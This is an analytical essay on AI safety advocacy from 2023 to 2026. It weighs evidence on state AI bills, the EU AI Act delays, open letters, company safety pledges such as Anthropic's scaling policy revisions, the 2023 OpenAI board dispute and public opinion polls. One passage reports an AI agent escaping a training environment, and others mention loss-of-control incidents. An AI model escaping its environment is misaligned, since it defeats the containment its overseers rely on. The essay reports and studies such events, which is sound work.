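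The history of the crypto industry suggests that AI investors would have organised even without a vetoed bill in Sacramento. Sledge traces the design of the AI super PACs to Fairshake, a committee that crypto companies used to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing critics. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. Fairshake seemed to succeed, and took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, as White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Investors had just watched that method appear to work and had far more at stake in AI, so they already had reason to repeat it.

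The timing also suggests that Leading the Future's donors were reacting to pending bills rather than to the veto. The group launched eleven months after the veto but only weeks after the Senate had voted to leave states free to regulate AI. At the time, RAISE was awaiting Hochul's signature and SB 53 was moving through the Assembly.

This supports Green-Lowe's view, at least for the large companies, that opponents appear whenever a serious bill does. If nobody had tried to pass a safety bill in 2024, the first bills of 2025 would probably have met much the same opposition, with less experienced defenders. SB 1047 may have brought that opposition forward by some months and shown opponents which arguments worked. Nobody can rule out a larger effect, because we can't observe what would have happened if Wiener had waited.

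### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Along with many instructions to federal agencies, it required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order rested on existing presidential powers, so it needed no vote in Congress and Donald Trump could revoke it alone. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised.

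The duty to report training runs and test results ended with the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, was at risk, as Leicht warned, but it survived. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it more work on national security and less on general safety. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations also survived in SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE. State legislators had copied part of the order's design before Trump revoked it, and he couldn't undo that by revoking the order.

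Green-Lowe complained that the order had made it harder to pass the laws that should have followed. Congress has passed no such law, but it had passed none before the order either, and Republicans who disliked AI regulation in 2025 also disliked state laws that had nothing to do with Biden. The order probably helped them describe safety testing as a Democratic policy, though how much that mattered is unknown.

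### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or operating medical devices, and require risk management, good records and human oversight. Developers of these systems were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards, which were not ready in time. Companies and several governments also argued that the rules would hold Europe back.

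The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties a few days before the first would have begun. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models, which Leicht's colleagues in the safety movement had fought to include, kept their original dates. Since August 2025, they have required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's early bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, also stayed, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

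European advocates therefore lost time on one part of a law that remains in force, whereas the American order was revoked in an afternoon. Opponents of the high-risk rules now have until late 2027 to seek another delay, and the first delay showed them that the EU will grant one. But each postponement needs a majority, and without one the duties take effect with no further legislation.

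## Open letters, company pledges and the OpenAI board dispute of 2023

From 2023, advocates relied on open letters and company pledges partly because neither needed a majority vote. Unlike a law, which stays in force until a legislature changes it, an open letter binds nobody, and a company can withdraw a pledge by publishing a new version of a document. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI took the much more forceful step of dismissing the company's chief executive.

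### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) reported that the first signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused its training in response.

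Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. That is probably too generous, since ChatGPT was already four months old and GPT-4 had just come out when the letter appeared. The institute's smaller claim, that UNESCO used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics, is easier to believe.

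The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published that May, made the much weaker demand that the world treat the risk as a priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and their companies continued to train models.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

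| Letter | Demand | Time limit | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, starting at once | A laboratory carries on training |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | None | Governments ignore the risk, or it comes to look imaginary |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until two conditions hold | None | A company builds it before they hold |

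The pause letter asked for a six-month pause that did not happen. It could also look like a false alarm, because laboratories soon released models more powerful than GPT-4 and no catastrophe followed, although the signatories had not predicted one within six months. The extinction statement avoided both problems by making no specific demand, which also let company heads sign it without committing to any change. The 2025 demand would fail most clearly if superintelligence were built, and the signatories' reputations would then matter little. It is harder for people who sign it to ignore, though it leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree.

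The signatures on the 2025 statement are some evidence about whether the first failure damaged the institute's credibility. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed in 2023, alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. So the institute could still recruit signatories, and from a wider range of backgrounds. But signing takes little effort, and anyone who had stopped listening after 2023 would be missing from the list.

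The refusal may also have had an option cost. One supporter of a pause wrote in 2026 that a short one would have done little good in itself, and that he would have backed it mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. If so, a public refusal might make them less likely. In August 2026, however, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, Fortune reported. This was one company's response to a security failure, and it was much shorter than the six months requested in the 2023 letter, but having ignored that letter did not stop OpenAI from pausing later for its own reasons.

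### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that the team never received anything close to that amount and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

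The promise was worded so loosely that a breach is hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which might arrive evenly over the four years or almost entirely in the fourth. Spread evenly, it would come to 5% of the July 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the team's share of the new total would be 0.5%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to. Kahn's sources correctly used the July 2023 total for comparison, although three years of the promised period remained. OpenAI later described the promise as one to safety research in general rather than to this team.

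Kahn, a journalist, inferred that the episode cast doubt on the company's other public commitments, but he did not measure anyone's trust. Resignations are somewhat better evidence, because leaving a well-paid job is a sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, said he quit because he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Fortune (2024) names eight more people who left, including the co-founder John Schulman, though they may have had other reasons. The doubts of former staff also show little about what legislators thought.

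### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They stayed in place when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

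Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publicise its defences against theft. Some high scores also mean little, because companies whose models make no images or audio automatically passed the items on labelling such material. The scores also cannot show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose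 because the first group's normal practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House created no system for checking compliance, so a company could fall short with little risk to its reputation.

The commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in early 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

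Four more companies joined later. Eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by November 2025, including all three from China, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives the same total in its undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but counts IBM and Samsung separately because each had published another kind of document.

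The twelve frameworks that did appear were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted every rival's best practices would have scored 54%, so the harsh standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

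Two companies weakened their frameworks while the study was under way. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, the company said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they note that practice inside a company can differ from its published policy.

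Under clauses like Google DeepMind's, one company's retreat can weaken another's pledge even if no trust is lost. When one developer releases a riskier model, the next developer's model seems to add less risk, so a rule that compares the two permits more risk.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. A sentence from the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

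Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests had turned out too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold; American politics had turned against regulation; and the strictest safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

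Anthropic replaced the old requirements with publicly stated safety goals, and would grade its own progress toward them. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It moved the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. Later that month, according to Anthropic's log of changes, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the newest version in METR's *Published company policies*.

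In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and that some now regarded every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. The blogger asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. This is one observer's testimony, with no figures for how common these reactions were.

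One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. A designer of the original idea, who later joined Anthropic, answered that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, though he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Leicht complained that listeners forget the hedges in warnings, but if the critics' recollections are right, some of Anthropic's own staff left the hedges out when describing the policy.

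### What a weakened pledge does to the next one

Outsiders want to know whether a company will keep its pledge when doing so hurts its business. In the early years they may not be able to tell from its behavior, because the pledge requires so little that a company can follow it without meaning it. They first get useful evidence when the models become powerful and the safeguards begin to slow the company down.

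Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is serious about its safety pledge. She expects a serious company to weaken its pledge 10% of the time, for good technical reasons, and an unserious one to do so 60% of the time. If the company weakens its pledge, her confidence that it is serious should fall to 14%. But if first drafts of such policies are often unworkable, so that even a serious company would weaken its pledge 50% of the time, her confidence should fall only to 45%. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's revision is about which of these two assumptions about serious companies is closer to the truth.

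The damage can spread to other companies' pledges if an observer judges them together. Anthropic scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the observer might reasonably expect less of the other companies.

Defenders of the revision reply that workable standards come from trying a first draft and correcting it. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and Europe later required developers to publish similar frameworks. The early pledges seem to have made these laws easier to pass, because legislators could require what several companies were already doing.

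California's SB 53 fines companies for breaking their published safety frameworks. This makes their pledges more believable but also gives them a reason to promise less.

Newsom signed SB 53 five months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so that change can't explain why the law contains no duty to stop. Any option cost would affect later legislation. Opponents of a compulsory pause will probably argue that even Anthropic found one unworkable. A legislator proposing one could answer that the company's main difficulty was acting alone, which a law covering every developer would remove.

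How a company revises a pledge should also affect how much trust it loses. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A company can protect itself further by stating in advance when it would stop complying. The people who first proposed these policies suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it said openly that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Invoking the clause would have kept the pledge intact and warned the public. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy before reaching that point.

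Another complaint is that the pledges diverted effort from laws. One critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety movement's talent and money went into conditional commitments and the tests they relied on, when advocates could have directly pressed governments to slow development. Others thought that figure was too high. The designer who had joined Anthropic replied that he had seen almost no political support for slowing AI down. If he was right, the movement gave up little by trying pledges first.

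### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, capped their returns, and left the non-profit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was endangering that mission.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, told him over a video call, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book about the company. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave almost no details. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She had earlier complained to the directors about Altman's management,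 but she soon began working to bring him back, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed. Altman returned under a reorganised board five days after his dismissal (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

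A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused the dispute, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Many commentators, however, described the dispute as a failed attempt by safety advocates to slow the company down. The directors' complaint did bear on safety, since a board can't supervise dangerous work if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. But the directors had explained very little, and outsiders judged them on that explanation.

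Some commentators argue that the episode discredited safety-minded oversight. On this view, the directors had more formal power over a leading laboratory than any regulator, used it without a public case or the staff's support, and lost within a week. Investors elsewhere would therefore resist giving safety-minded directors control, and other boards would hesitate to act. This is plausible, but the evidence is commentary rather than a measured change in what investors or boards did.

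The loss of options inside OpenAI is better documented. If the directors had waited, they would have kept their seats and could have acted later with better evidence. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team found it harder to get computing power after the dispute, although another said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work at the company, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

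However, part of the apparent damage was an existing weakness that the vote revealed. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use when nearly all the staff can leave with him. Waiting would not have removed this weakness, which might have become worse as the company grew richer.

Later evidence supported some of the directors' concerns. In May 2024 it emerged that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The New Yorker's investigation found that board members had considered the safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete.

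The most direct support came from Murati, who testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she did not believe he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, not whether the board had been right.

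Murati still defends her part in bringing Altman back, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him. Her testimony supports the directors' complaint about Altman but not their decision to remove him as they did. In 2024, two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded from the dispute that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under pressure from investors, and that governments had to regulate them. If legislators accept that, the board's defeat strengthens the case for a law. Murati's testimony did not restore the board's own power, because she gave it two and a half years after the vote, when most of the directors who could have used it had long since lost their seats.

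## Whether failed attempts moved public and political opinion on AI

Supporters of early attempts often argue that even a failed campaign widens the Overton window, making a proposal that politicians treat as extreme discussable sooner than it otherwise would be. The pause letter of March 2023 is a convenient test. No laboratory paused in response, but three and a half years later the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development.

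Researchers could test the prediction by repeating identically worded poll questions and asking people to rank AI among other issues. They could also track what legislators say in public, which bills they introduce and what company leaders will endorse. They would need to measure support and salience separately, because either can rise without the other.

### Support for slowing down

A few weeks after the letter appeared, Rethink Priorities estimated from a poll of 2,444 people that 51% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov had found 58 to 61% in favour. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities' question said only that some had, and that others disagreed. If wording accounts for most of that gap, a later poll with a different question could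 easily show a rise or fall in support that never happened. These figures also suggest that the public never saw a pause as extreme, so if anyone needed persuading to take the idea seriously, it was politicians.

Support for regulation seemed to jump at about the time of the letter, but differences in the polls' samples and wording probably explain much of the increase. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% of Americans in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour. People alarmed by the letter should not have become more optimistic about AI, yet the share expecting it to do more harm than good was lower in the second poll, at 31% compared with 41%.

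In repeated Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT's rapid spread, the release of GPT-4 and two open letters all came during that rise, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. The share then stayed about the same, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, despite two more years of warnings.

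In September 2026, a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The interviews began twelve days after the company heads had called for a slowdown, so the poll can't show whether the public held this view before the call or adopted it afterwards.

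Opinion may also have become more partisan. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause, but in the 2026 poll 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The questions were different, and Trump's opposition to slowing down could have produced such a gap without any failed bill. The parties still agreed that the government should keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, with similar answers from Democrats and Republicans.

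At least one advocate has cited the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries only once, in June 2025, so its survey can't show a fall. In a November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. The 67% and 36% figures probably come from polls that asked different questions. The 60% figure is safer to use, but it also comes from a mixture of polls, and the same paper mentions others in which concern about AI's harms declined.

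### Salience

Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives in 2023, and that 4% considered it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In Seismic's 2025 survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern.

AI was still not a leading issue in late 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the midterm elections. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had held first place for four years. AI could still have risen several places among lower-ranked issues.

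According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The letters received a great deal of press coverage, but apparently led few people to search for more information.

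People paid more attention when AI affected their own lives. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed.

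Opponents of data centres have also acted on their views. By spring 2026 more than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In 2025 such groups stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Most opponents of data centres object to water use, electricity bills and noise, and would probably have objected even without the letters about extinction.

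### Legislators and company leaders

Politicians have moved further than the salience polls suggest. In Britain, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their statement opens by citing a 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The 2023 statement had not slowed any company, but ControlAI could cite it as an authority. Signing a statement is easy, though, and the AI bill that British ministers had promised still stalled.

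In the United States, legislation now addresses the danger of losing control of AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. By September 2026, Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Other legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

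Employees of AI companies took a public position before their bosses did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed it the same day.

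On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Their proposal was less exact than the 2023 letter's demand. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.

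The change since 2023 looks smaller given what some of these people had already said. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their plea to keep the focus on systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". They also suggested a collective agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. OpenAI's leaders could therefore discuss shared limits in 2023 as long as the limits applied to future systems, and by 2026 they were willing to discuss them for systems they expected to build soon. Musk had signed the pause letter, so his agreement with Amodei was also little change from his earlier position.

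Company leaders also have motives that make their statements weak evidence of what they believe. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked for the race to slow. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Berkowitz thought putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

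Some of the companies' actions required sacrifices, which makes them better evidence. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic also disclosed a training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). However, these are the companies' own accounts of their sacrifices, and neither company has agreed to a limit that somebody else could enforce.

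### What changed their minds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. One was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, according to Brittney Ball's (2026) account of the essay in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei also called the 2023 letter premature. In his view, the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, and studying misalignment risks in them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

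Amodei, whose essay set off the September endorsements, credits events and pointedly does not credit the 2023 letter. He is not a neutral witness, because his company ignored the letter and calling it "premature" helps justify that decision. But the order of events supports him. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) ties the July statement to a security incident at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Data centres were unpopular, and the midterms were less than two months away. These developments would have put pressure on the companies even if nobody had asked for a pause in 2023.

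Incidents may have changed the views of government insiders too. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed national security professionals and found that 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. The lead author said the recent loss-of-control incidents had all happened after the survey closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. Surveying the same people again would give a rough measure of how much their views have changed.

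The early campaigns could still have influenced what people asked for once events had alarmed them. A legislator frightened by the Hugging Face hack could pick up proposals that advocates had been refining for three years. Kingdon calls this "softening up", and it would be a benefit of the early work whether or not the letter failed. There is equally little evidence for the fear that the letter's failure would put a slowdown out of reach for years. At most, the failure gave the word "pause" a poor reputation, which might be why Amodei preferred "pacing" and distanced himself from the earlier attempt, though he may simply have wanted something milder.

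ControlAI could test its own influence with fairly little effort. Its staff can't approach every parliamentarian at once, so they could draw lots to decide whom to brief first. If those briefed early went on to speak about AI risk more often than those still waiting, the briefings would be the likely cause. The team could also compare how the two groups react to the next serious incident, to learn whether an early warning prepares people to take a later one seriously.

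### The radical flank effect

Campaigners sometimes hope that an extreme group will make moderate ones look reasonable. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by a group with extreme tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 with online experiments on animal rights and climate change. They described the same moderate group to all participants and varied the description of a second group. When the second group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A second group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

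That last result makes the research hard to apply to AI, because PauseAI pursues radical demands through marches and petitions. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that PauseAI's call for a pause makes compulsory audits look moderate. They neither support nor refute the Overton-window argument, which concerns years of public debate rather than a few minutes of reading.

Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, but the public also has to see the two as clearly distinct. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could achieve this when their money comes from the same few donors. The Center for AI Safety seems to have had a similar worry. It hired John Sherman to run public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted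 the language.

In a much more serious case, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI safety insiders denouncing the violence while strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about it and asked how to pay the suspect's bail. These comments are weak evidence of wider public opinion, and no published survey seems to have compared support for moderate AI groups before and after the attack. The experiments are also a poor guide, because they described organised groups rather than one man acting alone.

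### Leicht's case against a movement, and the replies

In a 2025 essay, Leicht argued against building a popular AI safety movement, partly for fear that opponents would call public concern manufactured. He also argued that a movement needs a fixed demand to hold it together, while useful AI policy keeps changing. Campaigners who had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by 2025 have been stuck with an unworkable demand, and their followers would have felt betrayed if they dropped it. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but there is no similar way to measure a fall in extinction risk.

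He expected such a movement to drift towards causes that draw bigger crowds, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about catastrophe. The movement's mistakes would also hurt the expert groups, because few people know enough about AI safety to tell one organisation from another. He preferred small organisations that each speak for a particular constituency, as Encode does for young people.

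Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that turn up organised will shape the result. McCoy argued that if safety advocates stay away, their concerns will be left out. Sherman, whose main worry is extinction, thinks advocates have to reach that issue by "side roads" through children's safety and data centres. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes going to unions, churches and town halls and starting from a shared dislike of concentrated power. Leicht conceded to Transformer that insiders know far more about AI than everyone else, and that he had no solution to this gap.

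Events in the year after Leicht's essay supported his prediction more than his advice. Crowds did gather over water and electricity rather than extinction. But they gathered mostly without help from safety groups, so if those groups had stayed out of movement politics, they would have lost any influence over the movement without preventing it. His point about changing demands also applies less to a movement that asks for an outcome, because "Keep AI under human control" does not go out of date when training methods change. Leicht would answer that such a loose demand lets politicians choose whichever law is easiest to pass.

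The Congress that meets in January 2027 will include members who campaigned against data centres. If they vote for outside testing of advanced models, Sherman's indirect routes will have helped, but if they address only electricity prices, Leicht will have been right about what a popular movement ends up pursuing.
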